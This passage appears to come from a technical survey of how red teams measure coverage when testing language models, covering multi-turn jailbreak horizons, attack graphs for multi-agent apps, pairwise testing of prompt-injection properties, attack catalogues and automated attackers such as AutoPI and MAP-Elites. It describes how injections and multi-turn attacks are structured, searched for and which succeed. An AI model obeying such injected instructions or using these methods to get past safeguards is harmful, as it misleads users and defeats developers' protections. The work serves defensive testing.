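Their measurements inside the model are consistent with this. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Its strength was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third. Nearly all of the drop came by the end of the first turn, so the conversation's opening seems to have reduced the pattern's strength more than its length did.

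Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how far back the dependence goes. They took successful attacks, deleted the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the original score again, within a small tolerance:

H = min { k : score of the last k messages ≥ original score − ε }

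Among 111 successful five-turn attacks on a Llama 3.3 model, the average horizon was 51% of the messages, or between two and three of the five. Among two-turn attacks, the averages for two attackers were 73% and 68%. A two-turn attack can only have a horizon of 50% or 100%, so these averages mean 54% and 64% of the attacks worked with the final message alone.

The method probably underestimates the horizon slightly. Replies vary, and the researchers tried several lengths and kept the shortest that worked, so one lucky reply is enough to shorten the result. They also stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The attacker wrote the last messages after reading the replies to the first ones, and their wording still reflects what it learned.

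Their follow-up experiment shows that messages not needed to reach a given score can still affect what happens next. They took failed attacks on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and returned to the highest-scoring point in each. They then continued with either the full history up to that point or only the shortest part that reached the same score. For one attacker, continuing with the full history added 10.5 percentage points to the success rate, and continuing with the short one added 17.4. For a second attacker, the gains were 14.2 and 19.2 points. Both versions had the same last message and score, so a graph of moves and grades would put them in the same state, even though their success rates differed by five to seven points on average. The state summary therefore leaves out history that affects success, though this failure is smaller than the one Jordan found on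 Claude Opus 5.

The argument about extra tries is partly right. Novikova and colleagues found that their attacker discarded about half of its turns and tried again, and they describe this as an accurate account of how it works. But among versions with the same limit on tries, one that kept no record of its failed attempts succeeded on 36.1% of tasks within five runs, while one that kept a compact record succeeded on 51.1%. The number of tries can't explain that gap. The gap shows that the attacker's memory is useful, but not that the model's replies depend on a long history. Novikova and colleagues have not yet run the most direct test, a comparison of their attacker with the same number of independent single-turn attempts.

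Other comparisons are mixed. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) finds that whether several turns work better than one depends on the task and the model, but that later turns always reveal new kinds of failure. The second finding matters more for coverage. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single-turn and multi-turn tests of AI agents. The rates differed by 0.063 on average across eight models, and the multi-turn rate was higher for four and lower for four. The two tests were built separately, and the extra turns were steps in carrying out a task, so the comparison is weak evidence about conversations that a person is deliberately steering.

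These results aren't directly comparable because, as *MT-JailBench* points out, most multi-turn attacks come as complete packages, each with its own budget, judge and retry rule. Together, they still suggest that the opening and recent turns matter more than the full transcript, and that the last turn alone isn't quite enough. A state made of the last move and grade is therefore good enough for deciding what to test next, but riskier for calculating the probability of a whole path.

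Including one more turn of history in each state would improve the graph, but it would raise the number of transitions from 384 to 6,144. A smaller alternative is to keep the 24 states and record the opening move separately.

### Applications built from AI agents

Attack graphs carry over much more easily to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another, because these applications have real components. A developer can read each agent's job, tools and connections from the design.

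*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, a logic-based tool for network attack graphs, to applications with several language-model agents. The facts record which agent receives the user's input, which agents can send data to which, which can reach the internet, which language model each uses and which safeguards are missing. The rules describe how an attacker gets from one agent to the next.

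One of their two test cases is a trip planner with three agents. The first picks out the destination, the second researches it on the web and the third writes the itinerary. ATAG derives an attack in three steps:

planted instruction reaches the first agent → second agent visits a malicious site → third agent gives the user false information

The first step requires, among other things, that nobody filters the user's input. Adding a filter therefore removes the whole path, as blocking traffic between two servers does. In a conversation graph, however, no single fact about the chat model guarantees that a path is closed.

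The method is weakest in handling the unpredictability of the language models inside the agents. A rule treats "this model is vulnerable to this attack" as true, even though the attack may work only some of the time. ATAG accounts for this uncertainty at the scoring stage by using published attack success rates as likelihoods, but these rates are hard to compare across publications.

Gandhi and colleagues also had to create their own list of weaknesses, because they found no language-model equivalent of CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. When they published, their database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own tests.

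Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. However, they wrote the rules for those same attack scenarios, so the result shows that MulVAL can express such attacks, but not that it would find others. The web puzzles that Stevanovic and Wachter used were a harder test because other people had designed them. Gandhi and colleagues left larger applications for future work.

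Another risk is that the database's records are tied to particular model versions, so a developer who switches to a newer model with no records yet would get a graph with no attacks in it.

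## Choosing what counts as covered

A team can measure coverage against the set of moves, pairs of moves or whole paths in a conversation graph. The choice determines how much work 100% coverage takes and how much the team can still miss after reaching it.

### From single moves to whole paths

Software testers also draw programs as graphs, and they use a standard list of criteria to decide when they have tested a program enough. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) list these criteria from weak to strong in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*. Edge coverage requires the tests to use every edge, and edge-pair coverage requires every pair of consecutive edges. Prime path coverage requires every longest possible path that visits no node twice, except that it may end where it began. All-path coverage requires every path. On most graphs, tests that meet one criterion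 also meet the weaker ones.

Take the example with eight moves and five turns, and let each node be a move. An edge is then an ordered pair of moves, such as a persona followed by a direct request, and two edges in a row are a triple. With *m* moves there are mᵏ possible runs of *k* moves, and a conversation of *T* turns contains T − k + 1 runs of that length. This gives a minimum amount of work:

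fewest conversations = mᵏ ÷ (T − k + 1), rounded up

| Criterion | Number to cover | Most per conversation | Fewest conversations | Share of all five-move paths tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.006% |
| Every ordered pair | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0.05% |
| Every triple | 512 | 3 | 171 | 0.5% |
| Every run of four | 4,096 | 2 | 2,048 | 6.25% |
| Every path | 32,768 | 1 | 32,768 | 100% |

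Testers can reach these minimums. With only two moves, A and B, the single conversation A, A, B, B, A contains all four ordered pairs. With eight moves, a sequence of 65 moves can contain each of the 64 pairs exactly once. A tester can cut it into 16 conversations, each starting with the move that ended the one before. The same method works for triples.

Prime path coverage isn't in the table because it suits conversations badly. A graph where any move can follow any other has 109,600 prime paths, and only 2,080 of them fit into five turns. The criterion also doesn't require any sequence in which the tester repeats a move and then switches to another, though real attackers often do this.

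A team that ran the 16 conversations could truthfully report either 100% coverage of pairs or 0.05% coverage of paths. The low path coverage matters only if failures depend on long sequences. If a failure needs three particular moves in a row, the 16 conversations have less than a one in ten chance of including that sequence, because they contain at most 48 of the 512 triples.

In the replay experiment by Wei, Lee and Erichson, the last two or three messages of a successful five-turn attack were enough, on average, to repeat it. That makes pairs and triples a reasonable depth to aim for, though some attacks needed more. Finding an attack may also take more turns than repeating it.

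The minimums are optimistic in several ways:

- **Early endings.** A conversation that reaches full compliance on the second turn covers one pair instead of four. A weak model therefore takes more conversations to cover than a strong one.
- **The model's replies.** Separating a move that followed a refusal from one that followed partial compliance turns the 64 pairs into the 128 choices counted earlier. Covering those takes at least 32 conversations, and usually many more, because testers can't choose which reply they get.
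- **Single attempts.** If a move has a 10% chance of succeeding, a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Trying every pair 29 times takes at least 464 conversations. Doing the same for triples takes nearly 5,000, and for paths about 950,000.

Testing longer sequences also repeats the shorter ones, so depth and repetition conflict less than one would expect from these numbers. Running the pair suite eight times takes 128 conversations. Covering every triple once takes 171, a third more, and also tries every pair at least eight times, each time followed by a different move. A team that wants to measure the success rate of one particular step should instead repeat the same conversation exactly.

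Testers also have to define when one move "follows" another. The table counts only moves in consecutive turns. If a persona on turn one and a direct request on turn four also count as a pair, a conversation contains up to ten pairs, and the minimum could fall as low as seven conversations. One reason to use the looser rule is that an early refusal can lower compliance several turns later. But the looser rule also counts combinations whose effect may have been erased by the turns in between, so the stricter rule is the safer default.

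### Pairs of properties

Software testers use pairs in a second way, called pairwise testing. They list the properties that can vary between tests and check that every combination of settings for any two properties appears in at least one test, regardless of order. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The study covers injected text rather than dialogue, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

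Nine yes/no properties describe each attack. They include whether the text comes from a source the system trusts, whether the user can see it, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it tries to change what the agent remembers. These properties allow 2⁹ = 512 complete combinations but only 144 pairwise combinations, since there are 36 pairs of properties and four ways to set each pair.

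Chang and colleagues looked for these 144 combinations in nine published benchmarks and found that 19, or 13.2%, appeared in none of them. Most of the missing combinations paired two settings that are rare on their own, such as attacks that come in several pieces or change the agent's memory. Of the 36 such pairs, 15 were missing, compared with four of the other 108 combinations.

This is a poor result for the effort involved. Each attack has a setting for all nine properties and so covers 36 combinations. Six well-chosen attacks could cover all 144. In the first attack, every property would take its common setting. Across the other five, each property would take its rare setting in three attacks, with a different three for each property. Chang and colleagues say that people mistake a benchmark's size for its coverage. One of the nine benchmarks, for example, contains 208,095 distinct attacks,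 but they come from only four scenarios.

Adding the missing combinations can reveal failures. The researchers took 40 test cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents, in which GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted every attack. They rewrote each attack so that it took effect only under a certain condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without changing which tools it used. Seven of the 40 new versions succeeded. These properties may not fully explain the successes, because the original attacks had been public for two years and developers could have trained their models to resist them.

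Covering pairs is also only a first check, as the researchers say. A test suite with perfect pairwise coverage can miss a weakness that appears only when three properties occur together.

Pairwise testing works well for things that stay fixed throughout a conversation, such as the language, the system prompt or whether the model can use tools. It works less well for moves because it ignores their order, and asking for too much before a smaller request is a different attack from doing so afterwards. A team can combine the two methods, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Trying all 64 ordered pairs of moves on each of *MultiBreak*'s 26 harmful topics gives 1,664 combinations, which take at least 416 conversations to cover.

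### Catalogues as reference sets

A team can use a published catalogue of moves instead of writing its own. Teams that use the same catalogue measure coverage against the same denominator, as they do with ATT&CK in network security, but someone still has to decide what in the catalogue to count.

The largest attempt so far is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers and merged the results into 2,521 distinct attacks. The merging was necessary because researchers name attacks inconsistently, and one well-known method appeared under 29 names. The team then sorted the attacks into 507 types, including 106 of their own that none of the papers mentioned.

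Each type also has a place in a matrix of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims: harmful output, unauthorised actions, stolen information and disrupted service. The six columns are the defences the attack gets around, such as the model's training to resist persuasion or a filter on incoming text.

The researchers placed three main benchmarks in this matrix. HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful output, covers four cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents, both cover the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers. Iyer and colleagues' claim that the three benchmarks have no cells in common is therefore true only of HarmBench compared with the other two. Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%, and three more that the researchers checked added none.

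The same benchmarks can have very different coverage, depending on the denominator:

| What counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defences with at least one test | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Attack types that share a cell with a test | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Attacker's aims with at least one test | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Cells with at least one test | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells with more than partial testing | 4 of 24 | 17% |

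The gap between 25% and 81% exists because the benchmarks test the cells that researchers have studied most. The four cells that HarmBench covers contain 364 of the 507 attack types. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because, they argue, counting types confuses how much researchers have studied an attack with how dangerous it is. They add that a company facing attacks that run up its computing bill gains nothing from a hundred tests of persuasion.

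That is a good argument against the 81%, but it doesn't make 25% the true figure. Counting cells gives a cell with 125 types the same weight as a cell with one. The number of cells is also a choice, and the researchers accept that merging columns would raise the percentage and splitting them would lower it. One column is mostly attacks on the model's internal workings, many of which an ordinary user of a closed model can't attempt. A developer with good reason to leave that column out would get six of 20 cells, or 30%.

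More seriously, most of the types in the 81% have never been tested individually. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods. Even if each one matched a different type, they would test only 18 of the 364 types in HarmBench's cells, or 5%. The other types count as covered only because they share a cell with something HarmBench tests.

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt the service, whichever denominator is used. Identifying a specific gap like this is more useful to a tester than any of the percentages.

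Catalogues of this kind do little to help with testing sequences. Iyer and colleagues class multi-turn attacks as psychological manipulation, along with role-play and social engineering, so a team could try one path or all 32,768 and still be testing within that one category. The catalogue may also be missing attacks. Its 932 papers included only eight of the 26 relevant papers in another survey, although the researchers found the techniques from the missing 18 through other papers.

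PIAtlas, a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, is easier to turn into a list of moves. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that tries to put the field's knowledge in order, started from a question instead of a pile of papers: if the attacker's request stays the same, what else in the text can they change? They found six parts, and each became a class:

- the instruction itself;
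- where the text appears to come from;
- how easy the text is to read;
- the reason given for complying;
- the situation, such as a role or a fictional world;
- the form the response must take.

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the classes, and none includes attacks that change the situation. In a public competition against a live defence, attackers disguised their text in 69% of a sample of attacks, compared with 5% of the attacks in the benchmarks.

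Coverage also depends on which attacks a team counts. Agent-SafetyBench, a small benchmark, uses all six classes when all 24 of its attacks are counted, but only one class under the researchers' definition of prompt injection. That definition excludes 20 of the attacks, which are attempts to get around the model's safety training.

Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes heuristic and state what evidence would make them add a seventh. They also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and none required a seventh class. This is reassuring, although they matched the categories to the classes themselves.

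PIAtlas doesn't include the order of turns, but a team could label each turn with one of its entries and build a conversation graph from the labels. The number of conversations needed would depend on whether the team labeled turns by class or by technique. The six classes make 36 ordered pairs, which nine five-turn conversations can cover, while the 34 techniques make 1,156 pairs and need at least 289 such conversations. Many turns would need several labels, though, because a typical attack in the benchmarks uses two classes and three techniques at once.

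### Tried or succeeded

So far, a move or technique has counted as covered once somebody tried it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents an automated attacker built on PIAtlas, is stricter and counts a technique only if at least one attack using it succeeded. Similarly, *EvoFlint* (2026) describes its archive of multi-turn attacks as a coverage map of how the target fails.

AutoPI asks a language model to write an injection for every sub-technique in turn, of which its version of the catalogue has 132. It then rewrites the ones that fail. It stops work on a test case at the first success, so it gets through the whole list only on cases that resist this first round of attacks. Most cases did, on both of the models it attacked:

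| Target model | Sub-techniques tried | Sub-techniques that succeeded | Classes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 132 of 132 | 78 of 132 (59%) | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 132 of 132 | 10 of 132 (8%) | 5 of 6 |

Both tests were complete in the usual sense of coverage, but the second looks far less thorough by AutoPI's definition, mainly because Claude Haiku 5.5 is much harder to break. The researchers also ran fewer cases on it (97 instead of 949) and used a stricter rule for labelling successes. A model that resisted every attack would have 0% coverage by AutoPI's definition, the same as an untested model.

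AutoPI's measure is therefore a bad way to report how much of a model's behaviour somebody has examined, though it works well for comparing attackers on one fixed model, which is what Damianakis and Psounis designed it for. With the same computing budget against Qwen3.6-35B, a rival attacker called CtH broke 84% of the cases and AutoPI's full version broke 43%. But AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques and CtH with only 21, and over 99% of CtH's successes involved a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model on CtH's attacks would teach it mainly about false claims of authority.

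AutoPI's advantage looks real but modest. Its lead needs some discounting because it searches the same catalogue that the researchers use to score it. They tried to correct for this by labelling every attacker's successes from the text alone, without knowing the intended technique. They also compared the attackers at 98 successes each, where AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, the best rival 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue, AutoPI led on the harder cases, but the best rival matched or beat it across all cases.

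Labelling attacks from their text is a good habit for red teams too, because a language model asked to write a persona attack may write something else. A team that logged only the instruction would then count a persona attack as tried when it wasn't.

The two meanings measure different things, so a team should report both. For the eight-move example, it might say that it tried all 64 ordered pairs and that five led to a failure. Only the first figure is coverage in the sense used elsewhere in this report. The second counts known weaknesses, so a developer would want it to fall after repairs while the first stays at 100%.

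### Coverage inside the model

All of these criteria depend on a list that people wrote. An alternative is to measure what the tests do inside the model. When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers have found that certain directions in the space of hidden states correspond to concepts, including harmful ones.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use such directions as a reference set. Their method has three steps:

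1. Give the model 100 harmful prompts spread over the categories of interest, and record its hidden states.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which those states vary most.
3. Run the test prompts and measure how strongly each one activates each direction.

The activation of direction *j* by a prompt *x* is:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

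Here h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the 100 prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold. Another, a form of pairwise coverage, counts how many of the 2,016 pairs of directions are active together in at least one prompt.

To see whether the scores mean anything, Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts, added different kinds of prompts to it, and measured how much coverage rose. They compared RACC with older criteria that count active neurons, the model's individual computing units. These are averages over three models and all the criteria of each kind:

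| Prompts added | RACC, first benchmark | Neurons, first benchmark | RACC, second benchmark | Neurons, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Rephrased copies | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Prompts that broke the model | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

A team using neuron coverage could raise its score fastest by adding harmless questions, which makes the score useless for safety testing. Harmless questions barely raise RACC coverage, but RACC is less effective at distinguishing successful attacks from ordinary harmful prompts. On the first benchmark, successful attacks raised coverage only slightly more than ordinary harmful prompts did, and on Vicuna, one of the three models, the two gains were practically identical.

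RACC is also useful for choosing tests. The researchers mixed valid tests with an equal number of harmless or repetitive ones, then used each method to select half the pool. On the first benchmark, 70% of the tests selected with RACC were valid, compared with 25% for neuron coverage and about 50% expected from random selection.

The method needs the hidden states, so an outside tester who can only send messages to a closed model can't use it. The developer could, but the largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the results hold for frontier models. The study also covers only single prompts. A team could record the hidden state after every turn, but it would first have to check that the directions still mean the same thing in a conversation.

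RACC also depends partly on human lists, since its directions come from harmful prompts that someone chose. When the calibration prompts and the test prompts came from different categories of harm, the combined score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. A kind of harm that is missing from the 100 prompts may have no direction of its own, so a failure to test for it would not show up as a gap in coverage. The pairwise criterion can also overstate coverage. One ordinary-sounding question about protecting data from hackers activated 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

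### What speaks for each criterion

For a team testing a chat model from outside, ordered pairs are the best starting point. Pairs are the smallest unit in which one move can affect the next, almost any team can run 16 conversations, and a reader can understand a missing pair without training. If the team can run a few hundred conversations, it should move to triples because, as explained above, it would want to repeat the pairs anyway.

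Covering single moves is too weak to support a claim about conversations, but the two conversations it takes are a quick way to check that a new model version hasn't lost an obvious protection. Covering every path makes sense only for very small graphs. For example, three moves over three turns make 27 paths, and a team investigating one known weakness might want to test them all.

Pairwise testing of properties works alongside the move criteria. It is most useful for preventing a team from reporting full coverage of moves when every conversation was in English, with one system prompt and no tools.

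A shared catalogue is best when several teams need the same denominator, or when a team suspects that its own list is too narrow. It is better for finding empty areas than for producing a percentage. Counting successes is most useful to a developer who has to repair the model. RACC is most useful to a developer who has access to the model's internals and far more candidate prompts than they have time to run.

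A team that logs the moves of each conversation in order can calculate coverage of moves, pairs, triples and paths from the same log, so it doesn't have to use only one criterion. It should still name its main criterion before testing starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to publish whichever figure is highest.

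## Spending a limited test budget without narrowing the search

Repeating every triple of moves often enough to catch occasional failures takes thousands of conversations. Few teams can run that many for every new model version, so many use automated attackers that choose each test based on earlier results. These attackers usually find a failure sooner than a fixed list of tests, but they tend to find the same few kinds of failure.

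### Why automated searches narrow

Most automated attackers try to maximise a success score. Once an approach works, small variations on it will probably work too, while an unfamiliar approach will probably fail. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* notes that a single harmfulness score can therefore repeatedly select the same family of attacks.

OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, mainly through prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that in early runs against a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many targets at once helped, because no single trick worked on all of them. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine targets often failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight. The evidence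 that the final version's attacks are varied is weaker, since it comes mostly from reading them.

Damianakis and Psounis measured the narrowing with AutoPI, their prompt-injection attacker. They ran two search strategies against the same model, with up to 529 attempts per test case:

| Strategy | Test cases broken | Techniques that succeeded | Of those, found by attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework one strong starting attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 | 20 |
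| Sweep the catalogue, then rework what failed | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 24 |

In the first row, 99% of the successes still used a technique from the starting attack. Reworking an attack also depends on having a good one to start from. On a second benchmark, where the same starting attack broke nothing by itself, reworking it broke 12 of 41 cases and the sweep broke 14.

### Dropping a branch on thin evidence

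Pruning, or giving up on a group of possible conversations that looks unpromising, also narrows a search. On a network, an analyst can prove that some kinds of pruning don't change what an attacker can reach, but in a conversation, pruning is a guess based on a few replies, and the model might reply differently next time.

Suppose one branch makes the model fail in 10% of attempts, and the search drops any branch that produces no failure in three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of dropping this branch is 0.9³, or about 73%. In general, for a failure rate *p* and *n* attempts:

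P(dropped) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | Dropped after 3 clean attempts | After 10 | After 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 5% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

A search loses the most paths when it mistakenly drops a move early in the conversation. In the eight-move example, dropping one opening move removes 4,096 of the 32,768 five-move paths.

Treating a refusal as a sign that a branch is unpromising, as many searches do, can be badly wrong. A search that dropped every conversation at the first refusal would miss the effect Jordan found on Claude Opus 5, where asking for too much first made the model more likely to comply with a smaller request.

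Teams must prune, but they can treat dropped branches as postponed. The search should record how many attempts each dropped branch got, and the team should reserve part of the budget to reopen some of these branches at random. Three more attempts would lower the chance of missing the 10% branch from 73% to 53%. If reopened branches often produce failures, the pruning rule is too strict.

### Archives that keep the best attack of each kind

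MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, counters narrowing by comparing each attack only with others of the same kind. It divides the possible attacks into a grid and keeps the best one found in each cell. The kept attacks are called an archive.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used MAP-Elites to map single-message attacks on three models. One side of their grid was how indirect the request was, and the other was how much authority the user claimed. With 25 levels of each, the grid had 625 cells. The search worked like this:

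1. Start with 100 prompts, and have a language model assign each one to a cell based on its wording.
2. Send each prompt to the target model, and have judges score the reply for harm from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.
4. Pick a prompt from the archive and change it, for example by making the request less direct.
5. Assign the new prompt to a cell, send it and score the reply. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there.
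6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, in this case 15,000 times.

A weak attack of an unusual kind survives because nothing stronger shares its cell, and the search can later build on it. The coverage figure is the number of filled cells divided by the number of cells in the grid:

| Target model | Cells filled | Coverage | Cells with a harm score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 63% | 370 |
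| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36% | 146 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 452 | 72% | 0 |

Coverage was highest on the model where no attack succeeded. This is possible because a cell counts as filled once the search has tried an attack of that kind, whether or not the attack worked.

The zero for GPT-5 Mini also needs caution. Its scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so a slightly lower threshold would have turned many of its cells into failures. Three other attack methods also peaked at exactly 0.50 on this model, which suggests the limit may come from how the judges score its replies.

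The 36% coverage on GPT-OSS-20B describes one run of the search better than it describes the model. Munshi and colleagues read the low coverage as a hint that the model responds in a more complex way, but a prompt's cell depends on its wording, not on the model's reply. Sending GPT-OSS-20B each of the 452 prompts in the GPT-5 Mini archive once would have reached 72% coverage.

An older attack method, PAIR, filled 63% of the grid on GPT-OSS-20B but found only 73 harmful cells, half as many as MAP-Elites. Comparing the two by coverage alone would favor PAIR, even though it found fewer problems. The published comparison also has at least one error, since it lists 173 harmful cells for another method on Llama 3 8B but coverage of 7.2%, which is only 45 filled cells.

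For conversations, a team could use the 64 ordered pairs of moves as cells. Each cell would hold the conversation in which the model complied most fully right after that pair.

### What a full archive can certify

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out which safety claims an archive can support. They tested models that grade the steps of mathematical reasoning, but their argument about cells applies to any grid. They separate three figures that are easy to confuse:

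- visitation coverage, the share of cells where the search tried something;
- exploit coverage, the share where it found a failure;
- robustness coverage, the share where, after repairs, somebody has established an upper limit on how bad the remaining failures can be.

Only robustness coverage supports a guarantee, and the guarantee is about the average. Let ρ be the share of repaired cells, ε the worst severity that remains in them, and U the worst severity in all the other cells after the repair. Then:

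average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

Suppose a developer repairs 60 of 64 cells, reducing the severity of each to at most 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average severity across all 64 cells is then at most about 0.08, and at most four cells exceed 0.02. But an unrepaired cell could still have a severity of 1. Shihab and Afrin prove that no coverage figure below 100% can rule this out by itself.

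They also show the effect on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. They let MAP-Elites explore the grid and counted every cell it reached as repaired:

| Cells reached | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Stronger assumptions allow a worst-case guarantee. If no tested attack has severity above ε, every possible attack lies within a distance *r* of a tested one, and severity changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then the worst severity is at most ε + L·r. Nobody has a credible value of *L* for conversations, where a small change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance.

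On a real model with a grid of 25 cells, Shihab and Afrin found failures in 48% of cells both by random variation and by going through the grid in order. With the same number of attempts, MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of cells, and a search for the single worst failure found them in 12%. A team with 64 pairs of moves should therefore go through them in order. MAP-Elites makes more sense for a grid with hundreds of cells, or one where testers can't easily write an attack for a chosen cell.

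Two attacks in different cells can still be nearly the same. *T-MAP* (2026), which describes a MAP-Elites attacker for AI agents, therefore reports separate measures of how much the archived attacks differ in wording, meaning and the actions they cause.

### Whether variety costs success

An attacker that spends effort on variety might be expected to succeed less often. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, compared ten automated attackers, including their own, on 520 harmful requests. These are five of the seven multi-turn attackers, with success counted if any of ten attempts worked:

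| Attacker | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on Claude Opus 4.6 | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 0.17 |
| X-Teaming | 90.4% | 18.4% | 0.21 |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 36.0% | 0.26 |
| TROJail | 65.8% | 11.0% | 0.34 |
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 0.36 |

Among the earlier attackers, SEMA was the most successful on Llama, the model it had trained against, but the least diverse of the multi-turn attackers. This trade-off between success and diversity is weaker on Claude, where Crescendo was more successful and more diverse than SEMA. CoFiBreak did best on all three measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

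The diversity score measures the distance between the attacks' embeddings, after a correction that removes the topic. Without the correction, an attacker could raise its score just by changing the topic. In one test, prompts with the same harmful goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while prompts with the same strategy but different goals averaged 0.35.

CoFiBreak's training compares each attack with other attempts at the same request, giving one bonus for a rare strategy and another for a different persona and framing. Only attacks that are effective enough get these bonuses. When Song and colleagues removed that condition, the attacks became more varied, but success on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%. Roughly doubling the weight on variety lowered success within five attempts from 93% to 73%. Both tests used just 30 requests and one target model, but they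 suggest that a red team should reward variety only among attacks that work.

### When the discovery curve goes flat

Teams often decide when to stop testing by drawing a saturation curve, which plots the number of different kinds of failure found against the number of tests. A flat curve suggests that more testing is pointless, but that conclusion depends heavily on what the team counts as a different kind of failure.

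Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, generated attacks on AI agents that keep memory and instruction files between tasks. They sorted the attacks into nine risk categories and twelve strategies. Every category and every strategy appeared within the first 500 successful attacks, so a curve of either would be flat from then on. But of the 108 combinations of a risk with a strategy, the researchers had found just over 95 in tests where the malicious instructions were already in the agent's files, and just over 65 in tests where the attack had to put them there. Both numbers were still rising.

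Measuring coverage in finer units would make the search look even less complete. AutoRedClaw also records which of five types of file each attack targets, which gives 540 combinations for each kind of test. The 500 successes could not have covered all 540, even if each had used a different combination.

A curve can also go flat because the search is stuck. When AutoPI reworked its one strong starting attack, it found 20 techniques in the first 100 attempts and no new ones in the remaining 429. The sweep found 31 on the same model, so someone who saw only the flat curve might undercount the model's weaknesses. Before stopping, a team should redraw the curve with a finer unit and run a small batch of tests with a different search method.

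An attacker with more successes has had more chances to show variety, so two attackers' curves should be compared at the same number of successes. Song and colleagues put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and averaged the curves. At equal counts, CoFiBreak had used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA on three frontier models.

### Dividing the budget

The best evidence for combining search methods comes from He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, who built a tool at Google for finding prompt injections in AI agents. One part of the tool explores combinations that it hasn't yet confirmed, and another follows up promising ones. They ran each part alone and then both together:

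| Search | Attempts that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploration only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that looked only at success rates would choose follow-up over exploration and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Some of the gain from using both may come from extra tests, since follow-up and exploration can each propose up to eight per round.

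A reasonable starting point for conversational red teaming is to spend 40% of the budget on a systematic sweep, 40% on adaptive search and 20% on human testers. These shares are a judgement, not a measured optimum. They should be shares of cost, because some attempts cost far more than others. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attempt took 0.6 seconds of processor time with AutoPI and 14.5 seconds with a competing method, including that method's training.

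| Part of the budget | What it is for | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic sweep | Trying every combination on a list fixed in advance | The list, the moves actually sent, every grade, and the planned tests that did not run |
| Adaptive search | Following up near misses and reopening dropped branches | Every attempt, including refusals, and the number of attempts before the search dropped a branch |
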